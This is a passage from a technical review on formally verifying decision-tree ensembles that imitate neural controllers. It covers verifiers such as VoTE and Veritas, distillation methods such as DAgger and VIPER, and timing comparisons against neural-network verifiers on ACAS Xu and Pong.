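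Counting votes also avoids rounding errors in the total. But the method doesn't cover boosted trees, whose leaves hold arbitrary numbers, and it wouldn't work on the two braking trees for the same reason. It also doesn't quite fit the random forests that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verify, because those average the leaf values. A tree that gives braking 51% counts as much in a vote as one that gives it 99%, but adds much less to an average.

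### Searching for the worst case

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that treats verification as a search for the highest or lowest output in a region. The search is a variant of A*, a method best known for finding shortest routes on maps. Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time and gives each partial combination an optimistic estimate. The estimate is the total so far plus, for each remaining tree, the most extreme value of any leaf that still overlaps the chosen ones. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the most extreme estimate.

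Breaking R1 requires a low sum. Veritas would start with Tree 1, where the leaf for d below 8 gives an estimate of 1 + 0 = 1 and the leaf for d of 8 or more gives −1 + 0 = −1. It would extend the second leaf because its estimate is lower, and adding Tree 2's leaf for speeds below 12 completes the combination with a sum of −1. The only other partial combination has an estimate of 1, and an estimate is never higher than the lowest sum the combination can reach, so no sum can be below −1. Veritas can then stop without checking Tree 2 for d below 8.

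The search may still take too long on a large ensemble, but its best current estimate is a valid bound whenever it stops. To get a bound from the other side, Veritas runs a rougher search that multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor below 1. This favours combinations that are nearly complete, so it quickly finds real states with fairly extreme outputs. The factor rises towards 1 as the search goes on, and the two bounds converge. They often don't have to meet to check a rule such as R1, because the result depends only on which side of zero the worst sum lies.

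If a controller has more than two actions, the same search can maximise the score of a forbidden action minus the score of a permitted one. The forbidden action never wins if this difference stays below zero throughout the region. Devos and colleagues used such differences to test how much the pixels in an image of a digit must change before an ensemble with 50 trees per digit mistakes it for another digit. They calculated 12,600 bounds. Veritas reached an equally good bound faster than Chen and colleagues' method in 98% of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

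A second experiment is closer to checking a controller's rules. Devos and colleagues restricted the inputs to random ranges, some so wide that nearly every leaf remained reachable, and looked for the highest output of ensembles with 25 to 500 trees. With 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' method. When it didn't find the maximum, it still usually gave fairly close upper and lower bounds. On three of the four datasets, the gap between the bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. Bounds that far apart settle whether a rule holds only if zero does not lie between them.

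### How large can the ensemble be?

The most detailed timings come from VoTE. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles on 30,000 simulated encounters to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position and motion. For each of 3,000 test encounters, VoTE checked whether the prediction stayed the same when every input could change by up to 0.05. Most inputs were on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the experiment after adding 750,000 noisy copies of the encounters to the training data. The table gives the results for ensembles of 25 trees, with the accuracy from before the noise was added.

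| Ensemble | Depth | Accuracy | Time for 3,000 checks | Time after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 90.0% | 286 s | 904 s |
| Random forest | 15 | 92.9% | 1,651 s | 12,833 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 94.5% | 2,520 s | 53,387 s |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 93.8% | 2 s | 4 s |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 95.7% | 69 s | 142 s |
| Boosted trees | 15 | 96.0% | 511 s | 1,642 s |

Each check of the largest forest took less than a second at first, but about 18 seconds after the forest was trained on the noisy data. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that many branches of the original forests stopped well short of the maximum depth. The extra data made these branches grow deeper, which multiplied the leaf combinations. This is a problem for surrogates, because training on more data is the obvious way to make the copy more faithful, and a teacher network can label as many states as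 needed.

Boosted trees look like a much better choice here. At depth 5, ensembles of 20 or 25 trees took 1 to 4 seconds with or without the noise and were nearly as accurate as the deepest forest. At depth 10, they were more accurate than any forest.

But these checks covered tiny regions, each less than a millionth of the input space, whereas R1's region takes up 17.5% of the braking car's input space. VoTE also checked that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 over the whole input space. The forests passed in a fraction of a second, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 always stays in that range and the quick bounds are enough to prove it. The boosted trees needed the full list of equivalence classes. This took 2 seconds for 20 trees of depth 5, but 8,750 seconds for 25 trees of depth 15, 17 times as long as all 3,000 small checks on that ensemble.

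Listing the classes quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave up on an ensemble of only five trees after 72 hours. The trees mostly tested different pixels, so most combinations of their leaves were feasible. To check robustness on these images, they had to limit the changes to one 5 × 5 square of pixels at a time.

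Gisolfi repeated the collision experiment with the SAT encoding. It took 1,950 seconds for 25 trees of depth 20, somewhat less than VoTE, but for 20 trees it took 965 seconds, compared with 367 for VoTE. He copied VoTE's times from its paper and trained his own forests, so small differences mean little. On the digits, he let all the pixels change at once, which he describes as intractable for VoTE. Checking 10,500 images this way took about 8,900 seconds with 25 trees of depth 10.

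That description fits only the original VoTE. The 2021 version, which recomputes its bounds after every split, checked a forest of the same size on whole images in 21 seconds. The forests and computers were different, so comparing the running times isn't a fair test of the two methods, but the task had clearly become tractable.

The newer version of VoTE reached its limits in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2021 tests. With 75 trees of depth 5, it took 7,860 seconds to check the digits and left 84 images undecided after a minute each. Silva, a similar verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, took 9,710 seconds on the same forest and left 91 undecided. VoTE used 68 megabytes of memory, while Silva used about 51 gigabytes. Because VoTE needs so little memory, it can run many checks in parallel, and 32 processor cores cut its time to 296 seconds.

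### Training an ensemble that is easy to check

Calzavara and colleagues change the ensemble instead of building a faster verifier. In their large-spread ensembles, different trees' thresholds are far enough apart that an input change that flips one tree's prediction never interferes with a change that flips another's.

This makes robustness easy to check. The verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly, then sorts these changes by size. Suppose five trees need changes of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2. Flipping the majority means flipping three trees, and the first three need the smallest changes. If the limit applies to each input separately, the ensemble fails once the limit reaches 0.9. If it applies to the total change across inputs, the ensemble fails at 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.7. Traversing the trees takes time proportional to their N nodes, and sorting m trees takes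 m log m steps, so the total is O(N + m log m).

Training is more difficult. Calzavara and colleagues first tried to pick suitable trees from an ordinary random forest, but in their datasets every pair of trees had thresholds too close together. Choosing the trees is also NP-hard. Their algorithm instead adds trees one by one, preferring those with the fewest such conflicts, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. It discards a tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds. For larger ensembles, it can divide the inputs into groups and train separate trees on each group.

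The loss in accuracy varies a lot. The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees at the largest change that Calzavara and colleagues tested. Robustness is the share of test cases that the forest classifies correctly both unchanged and under every permitted change.

| Task | Permitted change | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
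|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Two types of clothing | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Some of the ordinary forests' figures are ranges because Silva couldn't decide every case in the time allowed. For the digits, checking the large-spread forest took 129 seconds in total. Silva took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest, with a limit of two minutes per image, and still left 168 images undecided. On the web spam data, the large-spread forest was nine points less accurate and only one point more robust than the ordinary forest, so the faster check is almost its only benefit.

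All four tasks have at least 254 inputs, and controllers usually have far fewer. With a permitted change of 0.05, as in the collision experiment, thresholds on the same input in different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, which is twice the permitted change. At most ten trees can therefore test an input that runs from 0 to 1. An ensemble with five or six inputs would quickly reach this limit, and dividing so few inputs into groups would leave each tree with very little information.

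### From finding violations to measuring them

A single counterexample doesn't show whether a fault affects one state in a million or one in ten. Several recent verifiers measure how widespread a violation is, mostly for a property called sensitivity. An ensemble is sensitive to an input if changing that input alone can change the output substantially. In a controller, a small error in one sensor might then lead to a different action. Unlike robustness around a given state, sensitivity concerns pairs of states anywhere in the input space.

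According to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026), earlier verifiers could already search for one such pair. One used linear constraints on true-or-false variables. A later one used an improved mixed-integer encoding, which handles larger ensembles and more than two classes and can look for pairs that resemble real data.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that estimates the share of inputs for which a permitted change alters the classification. The boxes of the feasible leaf combinations cover the input space without overlapping. For any two boxes with different outputs, BoxQTE can therefore work out exactly which inputs in one box a permitted change could move into the other. An SMT solver finds the pairs of boxes that contain violations, so BoxQTE doesn't have to check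 every pair. The tool gives lower and upper bounds on the share, which tighten as it runs.

Zhao and colleagues count only inputs that the ensemble classifies with more than a chosen level of confidence. Without this limit, a controller that brakes in some states and coasts in others could never meet a requirement that small input changes leave its decision unchanged. States right next to the boundary between braking and coasting would always violate it.

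XCount, the tool from Naik and colleagues, instead counts regions, which are the cells of the grid formed by all the trees' thresholds. It includes a cell if crossing a limited number of thresholds on the chosen inputs changes the output by more than a set amount. XCount represents the trees as decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the thresholds in a fixed order, merge identical branches and end in the output value. A single diagram for a whole ensemble soon becomes too large, so XCount fixes the chosen inputs to one pair of grid positions at a time, which removes many branches, and counts the cells for each pair. Some cells appear in the counts for several pairs, so XCount uses random sampling to estimate the total without counting them more than once.

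Naik and colleagues set the sampling so that the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. They tested 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with depths of 3 to 6 and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. XCount solved 1,552 of them, just under half, even though the trees were fairly shallow. The best alternative, a general-purpose counting tool called Ganak, solved 721, and a single diagram for the whole ensemble worked in only 153 cases.

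The share of regions counted can be very different from the share of states they cover. In the two-tree braking example, crossing one distance threshold changes the action from four of the nine grid cells (44%), but those cells cover 448 of the 800 units of area (56%). Many of the states in them are far from any threshold. At d = 39 and v = 15, the distance would have to fall by more than 15 before the car braked, but XCount would count the whole cell.

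## How is a tree ensemble fitted to a neural controller?

The simplest method, plain distillation, fits trees to states labelled with the teacher's actions. Ringer and Tokic (2026) did this for ten standard control tasks in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, with up to 1,024 leaves per tree. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 runs of their simulated drones, and kept another 20,000 pairs to measure fidelity.

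The usual training algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), grows a tree from the root, one test at a time. At each node it tries every input and threshold, and keeps the test that separates the actions best. The usual measure is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of the node's states that have a given action and the sum runs over the actions. It is 0 if every state has the same action, and 0.5 if the states are split evenly between two actions.

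Suppose the teacher is the braking network and the training states are spread uniformly over its input range. The best first test reduces the average impurity from 0.5 to 0.375, and two tests tie under CART's criterion: whether v is above 10, and whether d is at most 20. Either one gives a two-leaf tree with 75% fidelity, but only the second tree satisfies R1. If the car brakes only above speed 10, it never brakes when approaching at speed 9 and hits the obstacle. If it brakes within distance 20, it stops in time as long as it reaches that distance at a speed of 16 or less, assuming constant deceleration and the earlier stopping distance of 30 from speed 20.

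Fidelity also depends on the choice of inputs. Farooq and Iqbal reached only 78.2% with the drones' 14 raw measurements. Adding computed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 97.9% with trees of the same depth. In the braking example, adding v − d/2 as a third input would let a single test copy the network exactly. But the inputs would no longer vary independently. A leaf box might contain d = 10 and v = 10 together with a third input of −3, a combination that no real state has. A verifier that ignores the link between the inputs can return false counterexamples.

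### Where to sample the states

CART puts its leaves where the training data has many states with mixed labels. In a region without training states, the tree's action depends on where the nearest thresholds happened to fall. The sampling distribution therefore determines where the tree closely matches the controller.

Uniform sampling suits input-output rules because they apply to every state in a region, including states the machine rarely reaches. But the samples quickly become sparse as the number of inputs grows. A million states are equivalent to a grid with about 16 values per input for five inputs, but only about 4 for ten. Many of the samples may also be physically implausible. For example, a robot's neighbouring distance sensors usually give similar readings, but uniform sampling draws each reading independently, so the trees use leaves to fit differences between the readings that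 rarely occur.

The alternative is to record the states the teacher visits when it controls the machine. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues mostly did this in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, running each network from 5,000 random start states. For a small wheeled robot, they used 1,000,000 random states instead, because their model of the robot didn't support simulated runs.

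States from the teacher's runs leave a different gap, because they don't include states the teacher avoids. Suppose a car approaches the obstacle at speed 10. The braking network coasts until d = 20 and then slows the car roughly along the line v = d/2, so its runs never include a state like d = 8, v = 10. A tree trained on these runs may start braking slightly late, so the car is going faster than it ever did under the teacher at the same distance. The training data has no examples for such states, so the tree is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the states in the training data.

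*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this effect. Suppose a run has T steps, each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε on the states the teacher visits. The copy's expected total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any step and may affect all the remaining ones. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the excess can reach 40, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step.

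Collecting more of the teacher's runs may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to copy a person steering in a kart-racing game, and it kept falling off the track however many laps they recorded. The laps were nearly all alike, so they didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the copy got stuck whenever it ended up right next to one.

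### DAgger: labelling the student's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains the student (the copy) on states that the student itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label those states with the teacher's actions and add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
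4. Train a new student on the combined data and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the student that performs best in validation.

In the kart game, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. DAgger is still used for trees. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to distil policies into decision trees to explain them.

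With J as the expected total cost, the guarantee for DAgger is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + u·T·ε + O(1)

Here ε is the error rate of the best available student on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Bastani and colleagues give the example of cart-pole, where the controller earns no more reward once the pole falls.

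The braking car also has such states. At speed 10 it needs a distance of 7.5 to stop, so coasting even briefly at d = 8 may make a collision unavoidable. At d = 38 and v = 2, it hardly matters whether the car brakes or coasts. DAgger gives a mistake the same weight in either state.

### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues used to produce their verified trees, gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. It uses the teacher's action values. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and V(s) is the value of the teacher's own choice. The weight of a state is the gap between that choice and the worst action:

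w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

Suppose that at d = 8 and v = 10, braking is worth 100 and coasting is worth 10, so the weight is 90. If braking and coasting are worth 100 and 99 at d = 38 and v = 2, the weight there is 1.

Each round of VIPER has four steps:

1. Sample M runs with the latest tree, or with the teacher in the first round.
2. Label the states with the teacher's actions and add them to the dataset.
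3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best in validation. The third step lets ordinary CART account for the weights. The state with weight 90 appears in the training set about 90 times as often as the one with weight 1, so it has about 90 times as much influence on the choice of tests.

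The theorem behind VIPER says that, with high probability, at least one of the N students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T·ε + Õ(1)

where J is now the expected total reward with its sign reversed, Õ(1) hides a constant and logarithmic factors, and ε is the smallest average weighted error that any available student achieves on the states from all the rounds. The factor u has gone because the weights already include the cost of each mistake.

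The proof compares two runs. In one, the student acts for t steps before the teacher takes over, and in the other it acts for t + 1 steps. The runs differ in a single decision, where the student's action a lowers the total reward by V(s) − Q(s, a) on average. Adding up these differences over all the steps gives the total reward the student loses. Each difference is zero if the student agrees with the teacher and at most w(s) if it doesn't, so a small weighted error guarantees a small loss.

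Bastani and colleagues prove this for a version of the algorithm with a convex loss function, which trees don't have. They describe VIPER's use of CART as a heuristic, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trees it produces. The number of rounds the theorem requires also grows with T². For a run of T = 200 steps, it requires tens of thousands of rounds if the largest weight is around 1, while their Pong experiment used 80.

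Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a high expected reward, not that the student agrees with the teacher in most states. In one version of an example by Bastani and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks nine steps left and then turns down to an exit worth 33 points. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 10 of the 11 positions it visits, but it misses the turn and scores nothing. A student that always goes right agrees in only one of its 11 positions, but reaches another exit worth more than 32 points. VIPER's weighted loss favours the second student.

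That preference makes sense if the tree will replace the network. It is less suitable if the network stays in control and the tree is only used to study it, because the weighting moves disagreements to states where they reduce reward only slightly, and a safety rule may cover those states too.

Teacher networks trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) typically output a probability for each action but no action values. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of these probabilities as action values. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights each state by the gap between the two highest action scores. This weighting can miss important states. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the gap is zero, so the state never enters the training set.

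### How much smaller are VIPER's trees?

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong, using the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of the screen image. Scores range from −21 to 21. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

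This is probably because DAgger's trees use many of their nodes to copy the teacher in states where the paddle's movement makes no difference. Smaller trees are also faster to verify, in this case more than ten times faster.

That evidence comes from only one game, and the advantage doesn't always appear. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that VIPER performed about as well as a simpler version of DAgger when the trees were small.

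Later methods build on VIPER. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends it to several agents that must coordinate, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. MoËT divides the state space among several trees, and according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it achieves higher fidelity and reward than VIPER. However, the boundaries between the trees' regions can slant, so a verifier loses some of the benefit of working with boxes.

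### Fitting an ensemble

DAgger and VIPER can both train an ensemble in place of a single tree. The training target often changes too. Jain and colleagues record the teacher's value for every action and train the ensemble to predict these values. The values show which side of a decision boundary a state is on and how far away the boundary is, while an action label shows only the side.

The braking network's two scores always differ by v − d/2, a sum of one term for each input, so the ensemble can use a separate tree for each input. If one tree divides the speed into ten equal intervals and the other does the same for the distance, their sum gives the right action in 95% of the input space. A single tree could do equally well with 19 leaves, one fewer than the ensemble. But with five inputs that add up in the same way, five trees would need 50 leaves in total, while a single tree would need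 thousands. The ensemble would still have 100,000 feasible leaf combinations, so it may still be hard to verify despite being compact.

A disadvantage of predicting scores is that training reduces the error in the scores rather than the number of wrong actions. At d = 2 and v = 19, the braking network's scores differ by 18, so an error of 1 does not change the action. At d = 10 and v = 5.5, they differ by only 0.5, so the same error can change it. For the wheeled robot, which has only three actions, Jain and colleagues trained the ensembles to predict actions directly.

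A larger model isn't always a more accurate copy. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a single tree with 199 nodes matched the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes matched it in 63.3%. The training data contained three actions for each state, sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so the labels for a state could differ. The paper's likely explanation is that the forest blended these inconsistent labels, while the smaller tree picked up the most common action. Labelling each state with the teacher's most probable action would avoid the inconsistency.

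### Choosing the size

Jain and colleagues tried depths from 4 to 15 and ensembles of 5 to 30 trees. For most tasks, they tested each ensemble on runs from 10,000 start states, discarded any that proved unsafe and kept the one with the highest reward. If several were equally good, they preferred shallower trees, then fewer trees. Almost all the selected ensembles had a fidelity close to 100%. The main exception was for a logistics task based on the transport of aircraft parts at Airbus.

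This procedure considers size only to break ties, so it could select a much deeper ensemble for a tiny gain in reward. Extra depth can make verification hundreds of times slower, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's timings showed. It seems safer to set a minimum fidelity or reward first, and then choose the ensemble that meets it and is fastest to verify.

Farooq and Iqbal chose a depth of 15 for their single trees by weighing fidelity against verification time. Fidelity rose from 91.2% at depth 10 to 97.9% at depth 15, but only to 98.3% at depth 20. Trees of depth 20 had more than twice as many leaves as those of depth 15 and took 71% longer to verify.

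Another option is to grow a large tree and prune it. Ringer and Tokic count how often the controller visits each node and remove a batch of the least-visited ones. They run the smaller tree and accept the change only if the reward stays above a limit. If it doesn't, they split the batch in half and try again. On a lunar-landing task, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and lowered its average reward from about 237 to 206. But a controller may rarely visit the nodes that handle emergencies, so pruning could remove them with little effect on the average reward over ordinary runs. Verification should therefore come after pruning.

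### Training trees without a teacher

Copying the network may be the wrong goal for a small tree. *SPOT* (2025) describes an "imitation gap", meaning that the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) warns that a small tree can waste its limited capacity imitating a complicated policy. Both papers instead search for good trees directly, using a model of the environment.

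SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, trains a decision tree through reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks. PPO makes many small adjustments in the direction that increases reward, but a small adjustment to a threshold in a tree usually changes nothing, because each test's result is either yes or no. SYMPOL therefore uses the yes-or-no results when the tree acts, but calculates the adjustments as if the results could vary smoothly. The controller is an ordinary decision tree throughout training, so it doesn't need a final conversion that could change its behavior.

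SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average. On a pendulum swing-up task, where 0 is a perfect score, they averaged −323. Distilled trees with a maximum depth of 8 averaged −854, although they were generally several times larger. On a task with an underpowered car on a hill, the distilled trees scored slightly higher, 96 against 94.

These comparisons favour direct training partly because Marton and colleagues wanted trees small enough for people to read, but larger trees can still be verified. Ringer and Tokic averaged −207 on the pendulum using plain distillation with a limit of 1,024 leaves, although they used a different teacher.

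Ensembles can also learn directly from reward, without a teacher. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each training step calculates how the action scores should change to increase the reward, fits a new tree to those changes and adds it to the ensemble. The ensemble keeps growing during training, which makes it harder to verify. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) limits the number of trees. Before discarding an old tree, it trains new ones partly on the old tree's predictions, so it still uses some distillation.

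## How much faster is it to check an input-output rule?

Two studies timed the same kind of check on a neural network and on a decision tree. Wherever both checks finished, checking the tree was 4 to about 2,500 times faster. But both studies verified their networks with Reluplex, a tool from 2017. On ACAS Xu, the subject of the first study, newer network verifiers have since removed most of that advantage.

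### One table, 45 networks and a tree

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of scores for its five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means doing nothing, and the gentler turns are called "weak". The table took up about 2 GB, so researchers trained neural networks to replace it in a more compact form. Two of the table's seven inputs are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the researchers reduced to nine values. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network needs only the other five inputs. *Reluplex* describes these networks as an early prototype, intended to run on board aircraft.

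Gisolfi tested whether a decision tree could do the same job and be easier to verify. The original table isn't public, so he generated one that matched it as closely as he could, then fitted a single tree to the new table. He re-ran the Reluplex experiments with this table on his own computers, with a limit of 12 hours per rule, and checked the tree with his SAT encoding. He used eight of the ten standard rules, leaving out the two that concern the networks' numerical scores because his tree outputs only an advisory.

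The tree and the networks are independent copies of the same table, so the experiment compares how long the two kinds of model take to verify but doesn't measure how well a tree imitates a network.

| Rule | Networks | Time with Reluplex | Tree | Time with SAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | holds | 7,214 s | holds | 8.6 s | 837× |
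| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | broken | 21,145 s | holds | 81.4 s | 259× |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | broken | 2,809 s | broken | 9.0 s | 311× |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | undecided | over 43,200 s | broken | 6.6 s | over 6,515× |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | undecided | over 43,200 s | holds | 283.4 s | over 152× |
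| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | broken | 285 s | broken | 3.9 s | 74× |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | broken | 66 s | broken | 12.4 s | 5× |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | broken | 18,442 s | broken | 7.3 s | 2,522× |

Reluplex took almost 14 hours in total on the six rules it decided, compared with about two minutes for the tree. The speedup on a single rule is much less informative because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds, so a broken rule may take a minute or several hours depending on where the search starts. Rules 3 and 4 also apply to several networks, and the table gives one overall result for the set. Part of the speedup on those two rules therefore comes from checking one tree instead of dozens of networks.

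The rules also differ enormously in scope. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for MATLAB, lists their exact input ranges. Rule 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying fast towards the aircraft, which is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. Rule 7 covers every distance, angle and speed, and took the longest to check on the tree.

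### Why some verdicts differ

The tree broke five of the eight rules, so most of the fast checks ended by finding a fault. These faults don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. MathWorks proved rules 5, 6, 9 and 10 for the standard networks, which came from the original table, while Gisolfi's tree broke all four. His own networks also broke three of them, and Reluplex ran out of time on the fourth. The most likely explanation is that his table differs from the original in those regions. He expected a tree fitted to the original data to get the same verdicts as the original networks, but he couldn't test this.

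For rule 4, Reluplex found a counterexample in the networks, but the SAT solver proved that the tree has none, even though both were built from the same table. Gisolfi attributes the difference to how well each model fits the table. The networks gave the right advisory for 99.67% of their training data, and the tree for 100%.

That explanation is plausible. The tree satisfies rule 4 and agrees with every table row in its training data, so all of those rows in the rule's region must satisfy the rule too. The networks' counterexample is therefore either one of the 0.33% of rows they get wrong or a state between rows. Either way, the error comes from the networks, and a proof about the tree would not reveal it.

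However, the 100% is no evidence that the tree behaves sensibly between the states in its training data. The tree could keep growing until every leaf contained only one advisory, and a tree grown that way fits its training data perfectly unless two identical states have different labels. A real aircraft will nearly always be between the training states, because its distance and speed vary continuously.

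### From one tree to many

The table of results is for a single tree, which is the easy case. Gisolfi also tried trees of different sizes and found that the time to check a rule grew in proportion to the number of nodes, with one exception. He then built ensembles from trees with a maximum depth of 16, since deeper ones performed about the same. On most rules, the checking time grew roughly linearly with the number of trees, which is far better than the exponential growth possible in the worst case.

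Rule 7 didn't follow the linear trend, even when he repeated the experiment. He suggests that the solver may have more potential counterexamples to eliminate, or that the clauses it learns from contradictions may be less useful for this rule. The rule's scope supports the first explanation, because rule 7 leaves nearly all of the trees' tests open, while a rule limited to a small region fixes the results of most of them in advance. This exception is important even though it is only one rule in eight, because a global surrogate is most useful for rules that cover the whole input range.

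### Robustness in Pong

Bastani and colleagues made the second comparison on Atari Pong, using VIPER's 769-node tree, which played perfectly. They chose five states at random and calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree might choose a different action. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds.

They then used Reluplex to do the same for a neural network. Reluplex can only answer whether the action stays the same within a given distance, so they narrowed the distance down in four steps. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for the first four states, and the fifth was still unfinished after an hour. Checking the tree was about 4 times faster on the easiest state and more than 1,200 times faster on the hardest.

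The tree's teacher network took the game's screen images as input, so Bastani and colleagues had to train and check a new network that took the same inputs as the tree. They don't give the new network's size, which makes the checking times hard to interpret.

The difference in precision favoured the network, because Reluplex had to find the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree's answer was accurate to 0.00001. Each step of such a search can halve the remaining range, so Reluplex would have needed about 13 more steps per state to match the tree's precision.

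Tree size also affected checking time. DAgger's perfect-scoring tree, which was about ten times larger, took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Reluplex took about a third of that time on the network's easiest state, but much longer on the other four. A fitting method that produces an unnecessarily large tree can therefore eliminate the speed advantage on an easy state.

### Against newer network verifiers

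Reluplex was a reasonable choice in 2018, when Bastani and colleagues published their results, but was dated by 2022. The annual competition for network verifiers still uses the standard ACAS Xu networks, so its results show how much this matters. The competition applies rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six rules to a single network.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives a time for every check. Three of the seven tools decided all 186 checks within the time limit, and their verdicts agreed. The next table compares the tree's times with those of one of the three, nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor. The nnenum times include about 0.9 seconds of start-up per check. The results list the checks by number only, so matching them to the rules relies on their order and verdicts.

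| Rule | Gisolfi's tree | Standard networks with nnenum | Verdict for the standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 s | about 50 s for all 45 | holds for 42 |
| 4 | 81.4 s | about 50 s for all 45 | holds for 42 |
| 5 | 9.0 s | 1.9 s | holds |
| 6 | 6.6 s | 4.7 s | holds |
| 7 | 283.4 s | 32.7 s | broken |
| 8 | 3.9 s | 1.2 s | broken |
| 9 | 12.4 s | 2.9 s | holds |
| 10 | 7.3 s | 1.5 s | holds |

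The networks were faster to check than the tree on seven of the eight rules. The exception was rule 3, where starting nnenum 45 times took about 40 of the 50 seconds. Rule 7 was also the slowest for nnenum, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to it in 6.4 seconds, including about 6 seconds of start-up time.

This comparison isn't controlled, because the networks came from different tables, the computers were different, and several verdicts differ, which also affects the times. According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum ran on a server with 64 virtual processor cores, which may explain some of its lead over the tree but can't explain most of the progress since Reluplex. On rule 6, nnenum finished in less than five seconds, while Reluplex had no answer after 12 hours on a similar network. That is a factor of more than 9,000, and the 64 cores could account for a factor of 64 at most, if Reluplex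 used only one core of similar speed.

The tree times in both studies are also higher than they need to be. Gisolfi used a SAT solver to check a single tree, although one pass through the leaves is enough. Even for a tree with ten million leaves, comparing every leaf box with the region on seven inputs should take roughly a second. Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program for each leaf that had a different action. The method that Chen and colleagues published a year later uses only simple comparisons. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves and requires fewer than 3,000 comparisons, which take less than a millisecond.

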